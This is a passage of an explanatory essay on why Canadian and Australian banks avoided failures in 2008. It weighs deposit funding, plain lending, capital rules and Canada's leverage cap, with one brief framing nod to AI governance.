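# Why Canadian and Australian Banks Withstood the 2008 Crisis, and Whether Limiting Complexity to What Overseers Understand Can Work

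## What happened to Canadian and Australian banks in 2008

The financial crisis of 2007–09 began with falling house prices and unpaid mortgages in the United States and spread through banks and financial markets to most rich countries. Hundreds of American banks failed over the next few years, and the American and British governments put large sums into their biggest banks. In Canada and Australia, no large bank failed, and neither government put capital into a bank. *The Australian economy and the global downturn Part 1*, a 2011 Australian Treasury article by McDonald and Morling, counts them as the only advanced economies in the G20 where this was so.

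One explanation for the contrast is that supervisors in Canada and Australia kept banks to business the supervisors could understand. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would put a similar limit on how capable a system may become. Judging whether the supervisors' limits protected the banks requires some knowledge of how banks fail.

### How a bank fails

A bank with assets of 100, nearly all of them loans, might fund 95 by borrowing from depositors and investors. The remaining 5 is its capital, which belongs to its owners and absorbs losses first. Its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its capital, is 20. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Deposit Insurance for Banks and Credit Unions* describes two ways such a bank can become unable to repay its depositors.

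Losses are one way a highly leveraged bank can get into trouble. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, debts of 95 and capital of 5, so its leverage is 20. If borrowers default and it loses 2, its capital shrinks to 3 and its leverage jumps to almost 33. To get back to 20, it must shed 38 of loans or persuade investors to put in new capital. A loss of 5 would leave the owners with nothing, and any larger loss would make the bank insolvent.

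A sound bank with no bad loans can also fail if its lenders fear that it is unsound. Suppose that 60 of the 95 is deposits from ordinary savers, which tend to stay, and 35 is wholesale funding, which is borrowed from financial markets and comes due every few weeks or months. The bank's own loans run for years. If worried wholesale lenders decline to renew 20 and the bank has 4 in cash, it must quickly sell loans to raise the other 16. Buyers who know this might offer only three-quarters of what the loans are worth. The bank would then have to sell 21.3 of loans to raise 16, and the loss of 5.3 would exceed its entire capital.

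*The role of the RBA in Australia's crisis* explains that losses can set off a run, and a run can force sales that create losses. Only new capital can repair a loss, but when lenders leave, the authorities can keep a bank funded through liquidity support, meaning public loans, asset purchases or guarantees. The same paper concludes that the stress on Australian banks was not mainly about the quality of their assets. Both Australia and Canada supplied liquidity support, so saying that their banks received no public capital does not mean they received no public help.

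### Securitisation and structured credit

American mortgages reached banks around the world through securitisation, in which a lender sells several thousand mortgages to a separate company. The company pays for them by selling securities to investors, who receive the homeowners' repayments. The lender can then use the cash from the sale to make new loans.

Most such deals also divide the claims into layers. Suppose $100 of mortgages backs a bottom layer of $5, a middle layer of $15 and a top layer of $80. The bottom layer takes the first losses, the middle layer takes the next, and the top layer loses nothing until losses exceed $20. Rating agencies could therefore treat the top layer as very safe even when the mortgages were poor. Securities layered this way are called structured credit.

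Arrangers then repeated the process by buying middle layers from many different deals, pooling them and cutting the pool into layers again to produce a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). If losses on the mortgages in every pool reach 5 per cent, the CDO is untouched. At 10 per cent, each middle layer has lost a third of its value, and a CDO with the same 5-15-80 division has lost its bottom and middle layers and a sixth of its supposedly safe top layer. At 20 per cent, the whole CDO is worthless. The CDO's safety depended on the pools not going bad together, but a nationwide fall in house prices caused losses in all of them at once.

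Lenders who sold their loans on also took little care in making them because they did not expect to bear the losses, according to *The Global Financial Crisis*, an explainer from the Reserve Bank of Australia. Competition pushed them to lend more, and investors bought the resulting products believing the risk was very low.

American and British supervisors lost track of where that risk had gone. A supervisor examining one lender saw mortgages leave its books and had no easy way to learn who now stood to lose from them. Some banks held structured credit in off-balance-sheet vehicles, separate companies whose assets counted little or not at all towards the bank's capital requirement. The FDIC, the American deposit insurer, writes in its history *Crisis and Response* that the complexity of the securities and the lack of transparency masked the risk. The Bank for International Settlements, which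 serves central banks, adds in *The financial sector under stress*, a chapter of its 2009 annual report, that supervisors arguably underestimated how closely the firms along the securitisation chain depended on one another. Gaps between regulators do not seem to fully explain these failures. Several competing agencies each oversaw a part of the chain in the United States, but Britain had a single regulator for the whole financial sector, as the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Market Supervision* records, and its banks also got into serious trouble.

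### The two supervisors

Canada's prudential supervisor, the official body that judges whether a bank is sound enough to pay what it owes, is the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI). According to OSFI's *Our timeline*, the collapse of the Home Bank in 1923 led the government to found a bank inspectorate two years later. After Northland Bank and Canadian Commercial Bank failed in the 1980s, the government merged the inspectorate with the federal Department of Insurance to form OSFI in 1987. By law, OSFI must determine whether institutions are in sound financial condition and "strive to protect the rights and interests of depositors", policyholders and creditors, according to a briefing binder for its superintendent (OSFI, 2021).

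OSFI supervised banks, insurers, trust and loan companies and private pension plans. It did not regulate securities markets, which are a provincial responsibility in Canada. Each of the ten provinces and three territories had its own securities regulator, and a voluntary association with no legal authority coordinated them. A bank that owned a securities dealer answered to provincial regulators as well as to OSFI. Provinces also supervised most credit unions. Another federal agency took over consumer protection in 2001. Until 2012, OSFI did not oversee the Canada Mortgage and Housing Corporation, the state-owned company that insures a large share of Canadian mortgages against default.

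The Australian government created the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) on 1 July 1998, on the advice of a review of the financial system led by Stan Wallis. Until then the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) had supervised the banks, and a separate commission had supervised insurers and pension funds. The RBA's *Australia's New Financial Regulatory Framework* (1998) records that supervisory staff from both moved to APRA, which also took over the RBA's standards for banks. One reason for the change was that customers would be less likely to expect a rescue from a supervisor without a central bank's money. The government revived that expectation when it compensated policyholders of the insurer HIH, which collapsed in 2001.

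A separate body, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), became responsible for securities markets, company conduct and consumer protection. The Reserve Bank kept monetary policy and emergency lending. Finance companies, investment banks and property funds had no prudential supervisor, but they were a small part of the system.

Much of the trouble that did occur was outside the supervision of OSFI and APRA. In Canada, the market for short-term debt issued by vehicles without bank backing froze in August 2007. Australian savers lost money outside their banks. *The Australian Financial System in the 2000s* (Davis, 2011) lists the failure or forced restructuring of several highly indebted investment companies, including Allco, MFS and Babcock & Brown, along with brokers and financial advisers. About A$20 billion of investors' money was still frozen in property and mortgage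 funds at the end of the decade.

### Outcomes in four countries

The BIS chapter counts 25 failures of American deposit-taking institutions in 2008, with combined assets of $372 billion, of which Washington Mutual held $307 billion. The FDIC counts 489 failures from 2008 to 2013, most of them small community banks. Congress authorised $700 billion for a rescue fund in October 2008, and about $245 billion of it went to financial institutions as capital.

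British banks seldom formally failed, because the state stepped in first. The Treasury bought £66 billion of shares in Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and Lloyds, and the NAO reported that the shares had since lost more than £32 billion of their value (*HM Treasury resource accounts 2011 2012*). The government also nationalised Northern Rock and took on Bradford & Bingley (OBR, *Fiscal impact of the financial interventions*). David Lewis, a general manager at APRA, said in March 2009 that only two of Britain's five main high street banks were still in private hands (Lewis (2009), *How APRA is responding to the global financial crisis*).

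The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, reviewed both countries after the crisis. Its *Peer Review of Canada* (2012) found that no Canadian financial institution had failed or needed a capital injection or debt guarantee, and its *Peer Review of Australia* (2011) found that the banking sector had stayed profitable without public capital. Two of Australia's large banks bought smaller competitors during 2008, so the absence of failures does not mean that every bank stayed independent. The same caution applies even more to the United States, where stronger banks took over weakened ones that would otherwise have failed.

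The profit and loan figures below are for each country's major banks and come from the BIS.

| | Canada | Australia | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank failures | None | None | 489 (2008–13) | Few formal failures; several state takeovers |
| Public capital | None | None | About $245 billion | £66 billion in RBS and Lloyds alone |
| Pre-tax profit, % of assets, 2006 | 1.22 | 1.54 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
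| Pre-tax profit, % of assets, 2007 | 1.12 | 1.42 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Pre-tax profit, % of assets, 2008 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.36 | −0.10 |
| Provisions for bad loans, % of assets, 2008 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 1.11 | 0.40 |
| Non-performing loans, % of assets, 2008 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Economy | Recession milder than those of the early 1980s and early 1990s | One quarter of falling output | Worst recession since the 1930s | Severe recession |

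The two pairs of countries differed more clearly in their provisions for bad loans than in their profits. Canadian profits fell by more than half in 2008 and were not far above American ones, but American banks set aside about five times as much for bad loans. The comparison also makes Canada and Australia look a little better than they should. Canadian banks close their annual accounts at the end of October and the big Australian banks in June or September, so their 2008 results leave out most of the months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. One good year is also weak evidence that banks are sound. Spain's largest banks earned 1.10 per cent of assets in 2008, more than Australia's, but by 2012 Spain was borrowing from its euro-area partners to recapitalise other Spanish lenders.

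Share prices are a poor guide to how well the banks withstood the crisis. By November 2008 Australian shares had lost about half their value in a year, more than American shares had, although Australian banks earned more than American banks and needed no rescue. The market value of Australian banks fell from about three times the book value of their equity in 2007 to between 1 and 1.5 times at the end of the decade. Investors' willingness to supply new capital mattered more. Canadian banks kept raising equity from private investors throughout the crisis, and Australian banks sold large amounts of new shares.

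The wider economies also fared differently. Australian unemployment peaked at 5.8 per cent, against an average peak of 8.8 per cent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The United States lost 8.8 million jobs. Canada had a recession, but its output had recovered by early 2010. Cause runs in both directions, since failing banks deepen a recession and a deep recession produces bad loans. The FSB concluded that in Australia the resilience of the financial system "largely reflected the resilience of the economy at large".

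### The banks' record and the supervisors' record

All of this supports the claim that the banks did well. Showing that the supervisors also did well would require some evidence that banks would have taken more risk without OSFI or APRA. Australian banks had a commercial reason to avoid CDOs even if no supervisor had stopped them, because lending at home was more profitable and they were already borrowing abroad to fund it.

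Canada's history raises a similar doubt. The NBER's *Why Canada Didn't Have a Banking Crisis in 2008* (2011), which summarizes work by the economic historians Michael Bordo, Angela Redish and Hugh Rockoff, points out that no Canadian bank failed in the 1930s either, although the economy collapsed as badly as the American one. OSFI was created half a century later. Whatever protected Canadian banks in the Depression may also have protected them in 2008.

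Timing also played a part. Davis notes that at least one Australian bank had bought a moderate amount of CDOs and that sellers were still marketing them widely when the crisis began. If the crisis had begun later, Australian banks might have held many more.

People who credit the supervisors often argue by ruling out other explanations. McDonald and Morling observe that Australia and Canada had less strict regulation on paper than most OECD countries, and they infer that the quality of supervision made the difference. But ruling out strict rules still leaves several explanations besides good supervision. Many of the sources also had a stake in the answer. McDonald and Morling worked for the Treasury and quote its former head, Ken Henry, praising Australia's regulators. The FSB's reviews rest largely on national authorities' answers to a questionnaire. To his credit, Lewis gave weight not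 only to APRA but also to Australian banks' practice of keeping the loans they made and to the four pillars policy, which bans mergers among Australia's four largest banks. His more useful evidence is that in 2004, well before the crisis, APRA sharply raised the capital that banks had to hold against mortgages with little proof of the borrower's income.

Five explanations compete for the credit:

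- Banks in both countries mostly made plain loans to customers at home, kept those loans on their own books and paid for them with stable funding.
- Rules on capital, leverage and mortgages were stricter than the international minimum.
- A small group of large banks, safe from takeover and sure of good profits, had less reason to gamble.
- Supervisors practised intrusive supervision, which means that they questioned banks' business decisions and made banks change them, beyond checking that they followed the rules.
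- Government guarantees and central bank lending, together with a strong economy, carried the banks through.

Davis, who weighed most of these factors for Australia, thought it "difficult, if not impossible" to say how much each contributed. Strict rules and intrusive supervision would count in favour of OSFI and APRA, but plain lending, protection from takeover or a strong economy could have kept the banks safe even under ordinary supervisors.

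## The view that plain lending and stable deposits protected the banks

Canadian and Australian banks lent mostly to households and firms at home and kept most of the loans. Canadian banks also funded their loans largely with deposits. A bank can fail through losses or through a run, and this kind of business guards against both. A bank that knows its borrowers is less likely to suffer sudden losses, and savers with insured accounts have little reason to withdraw their money in a hurry.

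Loans averaged 72 per cent of assets at Australia's four largest banks, according to the political scientists Bell and Hindmoor (2016), in *Competition, Systemic Risk and Financial Stability*. At Barclays, one of Britain's biggest banks, they made up 28 per cent in 2006. Arjani and Paulin (2013), in *Lessons from the Financial Crisis*, compared banks around the world and found that trading in financial markets supplied 5 per cent of net revenue at the big Australian banks in 2006 and 12 per cent at the big Canadian ones, compared with 20 per cent at banks that later failed or needed rescue.

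### Keeping a loan or selling it

Suppose a lender makes 100 mortgages of $200,000 each. If it keeps them and earns 2 percentage points a year more than it pays for funding, it makes $400,000 a year. A default might cost it $60,000, so seven defaults would wipe out a year's earnings. The lender has good reason to check that borrowers have the income they claim and that the houses are worth their price.

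A lender that sells 100 mortgages totalling $20 million for a fee of 1 per cent makes $200,000 at once and loses nothing if a borrower defaults three years later. The easiest way for it to earn more is to make another 100 loans, and careful checks would only slow that down.

Arjani and Paulin note that before the crisis Canadian banks made most mortgages to hold on their own balance sheets, which gave them a reason to keep lending standards high. When they securitised mortgages, they did so mainly to raise cash and seldom to pass on the risk of default.

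A bank that had sold all its risk would have been safe, so selling loans does not by itself explain why American and British banks lost so much. Bell and Hindmoor describe how banks kept the top-rated layers of CDOs on their own balance sheets. The banks trusted the ratings and usually held credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default. A bank that kept to plain lending therefore avoided both making careless loans and holding securities built from other lenders' careless loans.

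### The Canadian mortgage

A Canadian home buyer usually takes about 25 years to repay a mortgage but fixes the interest rate for only five. A buyer who borrows C$200,000 at 6 per cent still owes about C$180,000 after five years, and must renew that loan at whatever rate then applies. The standard American mortgage has a rate fixed for 30 years.

The shorter term changes who bears interest-rate risk. Suppose an American bank lends at 6 per cent for thirty years and pays its depositors 4 per cent. If it later has to pay depositors 8 per cent, it loses $2 a year on every $100 lent for as long as the borrower keeps the loan. If rates fall instead, the borrower refinances, and the bank has to relend the money at a lower rate. Selling the loan to investors removes both problems. A Canadian bank can fund a five-year loan at 6 per cent with a five-year deposit at 4 per cent, so both rates reset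 together. The household bears the risk of higher rates, so the bank has one less reason to securitise.

Canadian law did much to produce this arrangement. Estevão, Duttagupta and colleagues (2009), in *Canada*, a set of International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff studies, trace it to two provisions. Federal deposit insurance did not cover deposits with terms over five years, so banks had no cheap, stable funding for longer loans. The Interest Act also effectively limited the early repayment penalty on most mortgages with terms over five years to three months' interest, so banks that offered them charged more to cover the risk of early repayment.

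Neither provision was a judgement by OSFI about how complicated a mortgage should be. The IMF study suggested that the government consider dropping both so that a market in longer-term loans could develop. Another chapter in the same volume attributed much of the banks' resilience to retail deposits.

Canadian households do not seem to have paid much for the simpler product. Advertised Canadian five-year rates averaged about one percentage point above American thirty-year rates, after adjusting for the different terms, but borrowers typically paid well below the advertised rate. About 68 per cent of households owned their homes in both countries. Canadian lenders usually tested whether borrowers could afford an adjustable-rate loan at the three-year fixed rate, which was normally higher than the loan's initial rate. American lenders used the current floating rate and, until shortly before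 the study, often an even lower introductory rate.

Around 2000, lenders had securitised roughly 10 per cent of Canadian mortgages and over half of American ones. Mortgage design only partly explains the difference, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies sponsored by the American government, also bought and guaranteed mortgages on a huge scale. The Canadian government later expanded securitisation with a new mortgage bond programme in 2001, and Arjani and Paulin report that by 2013 two public programmes supplied about a third of the country's mortgage finance. The loans in those programmes were insured against default, mostly by the state-owned insurer, so a Canadian bank could securitise a mortgage without giving investors a risk they did not understand. The small share of loans securitised in 2000 matters less than the fact that someone identifiable still stood to lose if a borrower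 defaulted.

### Huang and Ratnovski's test of deposit funding

The best-known evidence for the importance of deposits comes from Huang and Ratnovski's working paper *Why Are Canadian Banks More Resilient?* (2009). They studied the 72 commercial banks in OECD countries that had assets above €100 billion at the end of 2006, and looked for balance-sheet features that predicted how the banks would fare. Their chapter in Estevão and colleagues, published a few months earlier, sets out the data and the regressions.

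For each bank, they measured capital as a share of assets, liquid assets (those it could quickly turn into cash) as a share of debts, and deposits as a share of assets, all at the end of 2006. They measured performance by the fall in the bank's share price from January 2007 to January 2009, by whether that fall exceeded 70 or 85 per cent, and by whether a government had to step in. The table gives their figures for the Canadian banks and some others.

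| Bank | Capital, % of assets | Liquid assets, % of debts | Deposits, % of assets | Share price fall, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Bank of Canada | 4.3 | 32.1 | 65.1 | 44 |
| Bank of Montreal | 4.8 | 24.0 | 65.2 | 53 |
| Toronto Dominion | 5.7 | 24.4 | 67.9 | 43 |
| Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce (CIBC) | 4.1 | 26.0 | 68.2 | 54 |
| Scotiabank | 4.9 | 24.4 | 71.4 | 42 |
| Northern Rock | 3.2 | 6.7 | 28.7 | 100 |
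| RBS | 5.2 | 25.1 | 59.3 | 96 |
| Citigroup | 6.4 | 39.5 | 37.8 | 94 |
| JP Morgan Chase | 8.6 | 46.8 | 47.3 | 50 |
| Washington Mutual | 8.5 | 4.8 | 74.6 | 100 |

Canadian banks did not stand out on capital. Citigroup and Washington Mutual had higher capital ratios than any of them, and CIBC was only just above 4 per cent, the level below which Ratnovski and Huang found banks to be in real danger. The Canadian banks' liquid assets were only slightly above average. In *Why have Canadian banks been more resilient*, a summary of their work, the two economists concluded that Canadian balance sheets resembled those of other banks with "one notable exception", funding. All five banks were well above average in deposit funding, and most were in the top quarter.

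The April chapter said Canadian banks had "ample capital", but the later working paper called their capital and liquidity "not exceptionally strong", in a passage quoted in Investing Daily's *On Deposits*. The figures in the table fit the working paper's description better.

The regressions estimate how much capital, liquid assets, deposits and bank size each matter when the others are held constant. In the simplest version, a bank whose deposits were higher by 10 per cent of its assets had a share price fall about 5 percentage points smaller and was about 3 points less likely to come close to failure. The result is statistically strong, but the effect is moderate. Canadian banks had about 30 points more deposit funding than Citigroup, which would predict a share price fall about 15 points smaller, but the actual gap was about 47 points. The four factors together explained only 15 per cent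 of the variation in share price falls, although the regressions fitted imminent failures a good deal better.

A second version of the analysis suggests that deposits mattered mostly when a bank had very few of them. It adds indicators for banks with deposits below half of assets and for banks with capital below 4 per cent. Share prices fell a further 13 points in the first group and a further 22 in the second. With these indicators included, a higher deposit share no longer predicted a smaller fall. Canadian banks may have gained more from staying above these thresholds than from having among the highest deposit shares.

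A third version tested whether deposits could make up for thin capital. By its estimates, an extra 10 points of deposits went with a fall about 9 points smaller at a bank with 3 per cent capital, and about 4 points smaller at a bank with 5 per cent. The benefit disappeared at about 6.6 per cent capital. This makes sense, because a thinly capitalised bank most needs lenders who will not withdraw their money at the first bad news.

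The three ratios in the table measure how a bank funds its assets and how large its cushion is, but almost nothing about what those assets are. Washington Mutual had a higher deposit share than any Canadian bank and still failed, after lending heavily to American home buyers who could not repay. RBS had about the same capital and liquid assets as the Bank of Montreal and a deposit share only six points lower, yet it needed one of the largest rescues in the world. It had bought much of the Dutch bank ABN Amro in 2007 and held large amounts of structured credit.

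Arjani and Paulin ran a separate test with a different measure of success. They divided 78 banks in 20 countries into those that went bankrupt, were taken over or received public capital, and those that did not. Each group happened to contain 39 banks. Short-term borrowing other than deposits supplied 35 per cent of the first group's funding and 21 per cent of the second's. Of the 25 banks that relied on it most, 22 were in the first group. The two groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree in leverage or the standard measure of regulatory capital, though the data left out off-balance-sheet commitments. The finding about funding is more convincing because this test does not use share prices.

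Their interpretation needs more caution. Arjani worked at OSFI and Paulin at the Bank of Canada, and they concluded that the Canadian authorities had actively fostered good risk management. Their data do not measure risk management, so they inferred it from the banks' funding, liquid assets and trading, all of which could have other causes.

In their working paper, Huang and Ratnovski offer some reasons why Canadian banks could rely on deposits. The large banks had branches across the country, sold savers everything from current accounts to investment funds, and faced limited competition for savings from other firms. They also grew more slowly than American banks, so they had less need to borrow in the markets. Huang and Ratnovski also attribute the banks' resilience to regulations and market conditions that gave Canadian banks less reason to take excessive risks.

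### Why plain lending was enough

A bank can stay with plain lending only if its shareholders are satisfied with the profits. Bell and Hindmoor make this point central to *Masters of the Universe, Slaves of the Market* (2015). They argue that American and British banks turned to highly leveraged trading in mortgage securities because they were under strong pressure to raise profits and could no longer earn enough from ordinary loans. Canadian and Australian banks could still earn enough from ordinary loans.

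British lending had become less profitable. The gap between what banks charged borrowers and what they paid savers fell from 3.9 per cent in 1979 to 1.1 per cent in 2006, and by 2006 the average leverage of British banks exceeded 40. HBOS, a large British mortgage lender, is an example of how this pressure led to riskier lending. In 2007 the bank announced that its share of new mortgages had fallen from 20 to 8 per cent, and within days its market value had dropped by more than £1 billion. Its head of retail banking, Benny Higgins, refused to introduce riskier mortgages and resigned a few months later. The bank then lowered its credit standards and began offering mortgages worth 125 per cent of the home's value.

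Ric Battellino of the RBA said that Australian banks did not need to take on new kinds of risk because they could expand by 15 per cent a year through profitable lending at home. The five largest earned a pre-tax return on equity of 28 per cent in 2007, according to the RBA's *Financial Stability Review* (2008). Arjani and Paulin estimate that Canada's big banks earned 25 to 30 per cent on their ordinary domestic business in 2006.

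Return on equity is roughly the return on assets multiplied by leverage. To reach a 28 per cent return on equity, an Australian bank that earned 1.42 per cent on its assets, the average for 2007, needed leverage of about 20, while a British bank that earned 0.90 per cent, the average for 2006, needed about 31. The leverage of the four largest Australian banks rose only from 15 in 2000 to 19 in 2007.

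The argument fits Britain better than the United States. Large American banks earned 1.71 per cent on their assets in 2006, more than Australian or Canadian banks did, so a shortage of profit cannot have driven them. In the American case, Bell and Hindmoor put more weight on pressure from investors who compared each bank with its rivals. Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, earned a return on equity of 15.8 per cent in 2004, only about a point less than Goldman Sachs, but in June 2005 eight major shareholders and former managers publicly attacked its chief executive, Philip Purcell, for weak performance. His replacement, John Mack, tried to catch up with rivals in areas such as residential mortgages and equity derivatives. Rules that prevented takeovers among the largest banks partly sheltered Australian and Canadian bankers from such pressure.

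The lending margin of Australia's five largest banks also fell, from 3.4 to 2.2 per cent in the decade to 2007, yet trading stayed at about 5 per cent of their income. They made up for thinner margins by lending much more, and growth in household credit peaked at nearly 20 per cent a year in late 2003.

Growth at that pace carries risks. Loans made with little proof of the borrower's income rose from 3 per cent of new Australian housing loans in 2002 to 10 per cent in 2006, and lenders also relaxed their tests of whether borrowers could afford repayments. The closest Australian equivalent to American subprime mortgages still made up less than 1 per cent of the total, against about 13 per cent in the United States. Plain loans are safe only while borrowers can repay them. Bell and Hindmoor say that Spain's banks followed much the same traditional model, yet Spain later had to rescue banks.

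Bell and Hindmoor rely on a comparison of four countries and on what bankers told them and wrote. They make a good case about the bankers' motives, but showing that competition caused the difference in outcomes is harder. In 2016 they were still looking for a way to measure competitive pressure separately from its effects.

### Australia's dependence on borrowed money

If deposits were what protected banks, Australia's should have been in trouble. RBA figures for July 2007, just before the crisis began, show how banks operating in Australia funded themselves:

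| Source of funding | Share of liabilities, % |
|---|---|
| Deposits | 42 |
| of which from households | 17 |
| Domestic wholesale funding and other liabilities | 31 |
| Borrowing from abroad | 27 |

The big Canadian banks had deposits worth 65 to 71 per cent of their assets. Part of the gap between them and Australian banks comes from how deposits are counted. The RBA treats certificates of deposit, which are tradable claims on a bank, as wholesale funding, while Canadian statistics count them as deposits. *Trends in the Funding and Lending Behaviour of Australian Banks* (2013), an RBA paper, estimates that counting them the Canadian way would add about ten percentage points to Australia's deposit share. Australian banks would still have a much lower share than Canadian banks.

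The same paper attributes this to two decades in which Australian households borrowed faster than they saved in bank accounts. Australia's compulsory pension system took a large share of their savings, and much of what remained went into housing. Banks filled the gap with market borrowing, much of it from abroad. They also made more use of securitisation, which funded about a twentieth of Australian housing loans in the mid-1990s and more than a fifth by mid-2007.

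In Australia, the boom in home lending gave banks good profits without CDOs, but lending also grew faster than their deposits and made them dependent on the markets for funding. This makes it hard to credit both plain lending and stable deposits with protecting the banks.

How exposed Australian banks were to short-term funding depends on the measure. On Arjani and Paulin's figures for 2006, short-term borrowing supplied 20.5 per cent of the big Australian banks' funding, close to the Canadian figure of 18.2 per cent and far below the 35 per cent at banks that failed or needed rescue. But the RBA's *Financial Stability Review* (2012) shows short-term debt from domestic markets peaking at more than 20 per cent of funding, and short-term debt from abroad at 15 per cent. Those peaks came at slightly different times and cover all banks in Australia, including foreign-owned ones, but together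 they are about as high as the average for the banks that got into trouble. Australian banks' liquid assets also covered only 60 per cent of their short-term borrowing, compared with 98 per cent at banks that failed or needed rescue.

In August and September 2007, investors around the world became reluctant to lend to banks, and Northern Rock lost its funding. Australian banks paid more for funds and borrowed for shorter terms, but their foreign liabilities still rose by A$13 billion over the two months and their domestic lending by A$40 billion, according to the RBA's *Statement on Monetary Policy* (2007). Household deposits grew at an annual rate of about 20 per cent in the six months to January 2008.

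The RBA attributed the banks' access to funding to their strong finances and very small holdings of American subprime mortgages. It later added that borrowing from global investors had encouraged the banks to keep their assets sound, because such investors look closely at what a bank owns. Huang and Ratnovski have argued nearly the opposite. In their model, short-term wholesale lenders expect to withdraw their money before anyone else, so they have little reason to look closely and may run at the first sign of bad news. The first year of the crisis in Australia supports the RBA's account. Evidence from the year after Lehman failed is inconclusive, because the government guaranteed the banks' borrowing in October 2008 and we don't know what lenders would have done without the guarantee.

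A bank could survive without a large share of deposits, at least when its loans were good and the state was ready to help. The terms of its borrowing also mattered. According to RBA figures, about two-thirds of the debt securities that Australian banks had sold abroad in mid-2008 ran for more than a year, so only part of the money came due at any one time. The banks also hedged almost all of their foreign-currency borrowing, so a fall in the Australian dollar did not increase what they owed.

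Funding still helps explain why Australian banks needed a guarantee on their borrowing and Canadian banks did not. It also explains which Australian lenders suffered most. Lenders without deposits had used securitisation to raise their share of housing credit from under 2 per cent in the late 1990s to more than 10 per cent. Australian lenders issued A$45 billion of mortgage-backed securities in the first half of 2007, but less than A$6 billion between July 2007 and March 2008. Lenders that depended on this market had to cut back their lending or rely on credit from the banks.

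Australian banks survived the crisis but still moved to more stable funding. Short-term domestic debt fell from more than 20 per cent of their funding in early 2008 to around 10 per cent in 2012, and deposits replaced much of it. Regulators, rating agencies and investors pressed them to make the change.

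## The view that stricter rules protected the banks

A strict rule can limit a bank's risks even when its managers want to take more. Supporters of this view point to several written rules in Canada and Australia that were tighter than the international minimum. That minimum came from the common capital standards agreed in 1988 by the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors. The standards required a bank to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. An ordinary business loan counted in full and most home loans counted at half their value, so a bank needed $8 of capital against $100 of business loans and $4 against $100 of mortgages.

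Neither country had an especially large number of banking rules. Lewis said that APRA had far fewer rules than applied to American banks, and McDonald and Morling found that regulation on paper was lighter in both countries than in most of the OECD. The argument that stricter rules protected the banks therefore depends on a few rules being strict where it mattered.

### Capital above the minimum

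The Basel standard required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets, at least half of it Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. OSFI expected Canadian banks to hold 7 per cent in Tier 1 capital and 10 per cent in total. A bank with C$100 billion of risk-weighted assets therefore needed C$10 billion of capital, C$2 billion more than the Basel minimum.

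APRA kept the 8 per cent minimum but was stricter about what counted as capital. Suppose a bank pays a mortgage broker A$2,000 for bringing in a loan. Accounting rules might let the bank record the payment as an asset and spread the cost over the life of the loan, so its capital does not immediately fall by A$2,000. But nobody would buy that asset from a bank in trouble, so it cannot absorb losses. APRA stopped banks from counting such commissions and loan-origination fees towards their capital, as its chairman, John Laker, explained in a 2004 speech quoted in Bright Law's *APRA Standards*. APRA was also conservative about how much of a bank's Tier 1 capital could be anything other than ordinary shares and retained profits.

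In *The regulatory landscape 2009-2010* (2009), Laker acknowledged the big Australian banks' complaint that these definitions made their capital ratios look lower than those of foreign rivals. Two years later, in *APRA's Basel III implementation introductory remarks* (2011), he noted that the FSB and the IMF had recognised APRA's stricter approach, and that new international rules would bring other countries closer to it. Because APRA's definitions were stricter, comparisons of published ratios understate how well capitalised Australian banks were.

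### The Canadian cap on leverage

Canada also limited banks' leverage, or how large they could grow relative to their capital, however safe their assets seemed. According to *Regulatory Constraints on Bank Leverage* (2009), by the Bank of Canada economists Bordeleau, Crawford and Graham, the average leverage of the major Canadian banks reached about 40 in 1980, and some banks had gone as high as 50. Parliament gave the authorities power to set a limit that year. They capped leverage at 30 from 1982 and 20 from 1991, and from 2000 let banks in good standing apply for a limit of up to 23.

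A bank loses all its capital when its assets fall in value by a share equal to 1 divided by its leverage. That share is 5 per cent at leverage of 20, 3 per cent at 33 (the most that the Basel Committee's post-crisis leverage rule allows) and 2 per cent at 50. Suppose two banks each have assets of $100 billion, one with capital of $5 billion and the other with $3 billion, and both sets of assets lose 4 per cent of their value. The first bank still has $1 billion of capital, though it would need to raise more at once, while the second owes $1 billion more than it owns.

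OSFI set the limit bank by bank. A new bank might start at 5, and many small banks operated at between 10 and 12. Five of the six largest had a limit of 23 for at least part of the period after 2000. To get a limit of 23, a bank had to show that it had no undue risk concentrations and that it would use the extra room for lower-risk business such as home loans. If a bank with a higher limit exceeded it, OSFI would cut the limit for at least four quarters.

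This penalty gave banks a reason to stay well below their limits. On average, each of the six largest kept its leverage between 3.5 and 5 points below its own limit from 1992 to early 2009. When the gap became small, two of them grew their assets by 0.8 per cent a quarter instead of 3.3 per cent, and their capital by 3.9 per cent instead of 0.6. The other four also built up capital faster near the limit, but they did not noticeably slow their lending. So the cap seems to have affected banks that never reached it.

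The cap probably also made American mortgage securities less attractive. Tiff Macklem, then the senior deputy governor of the Bank of Canada, told a parliamentary committee in April 2014 that it made buying securitised subprime mortgages with borrowed money a poor business (openparliament.ca, 2014). If a top-rated security pays 0.3 percentage points more than the bank's cost of funds, the bank earns 30 cents a year on $100. If the rules require only $1 of capital against the security, that is a 30 per cent return on capital. Under a cap of 20, every $100 of assets requires $5 of capital, so the return falls to 6 per cent. Under the same cap, a mortgage with a margin of 2 percentage points would earn 40 per cent before costs.

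The cap could also push a bank towards riskier loans, since a capped bank wants the highest return on each dollar of assets. Bordeleau and colleagues found little sign of this in Canada. Risk-weighted assets had fallen as a share of total assets since the mid-1990s, and Canadian banks lost less in the crisis, relative to their equity, than many foreign banks. The first finding is weaker evidence than the second because the risk weights had proved unreliable. The cap also did not stop CIBC from losing billions of dollars on structured credit.

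### Off-balance-sheet vehicles

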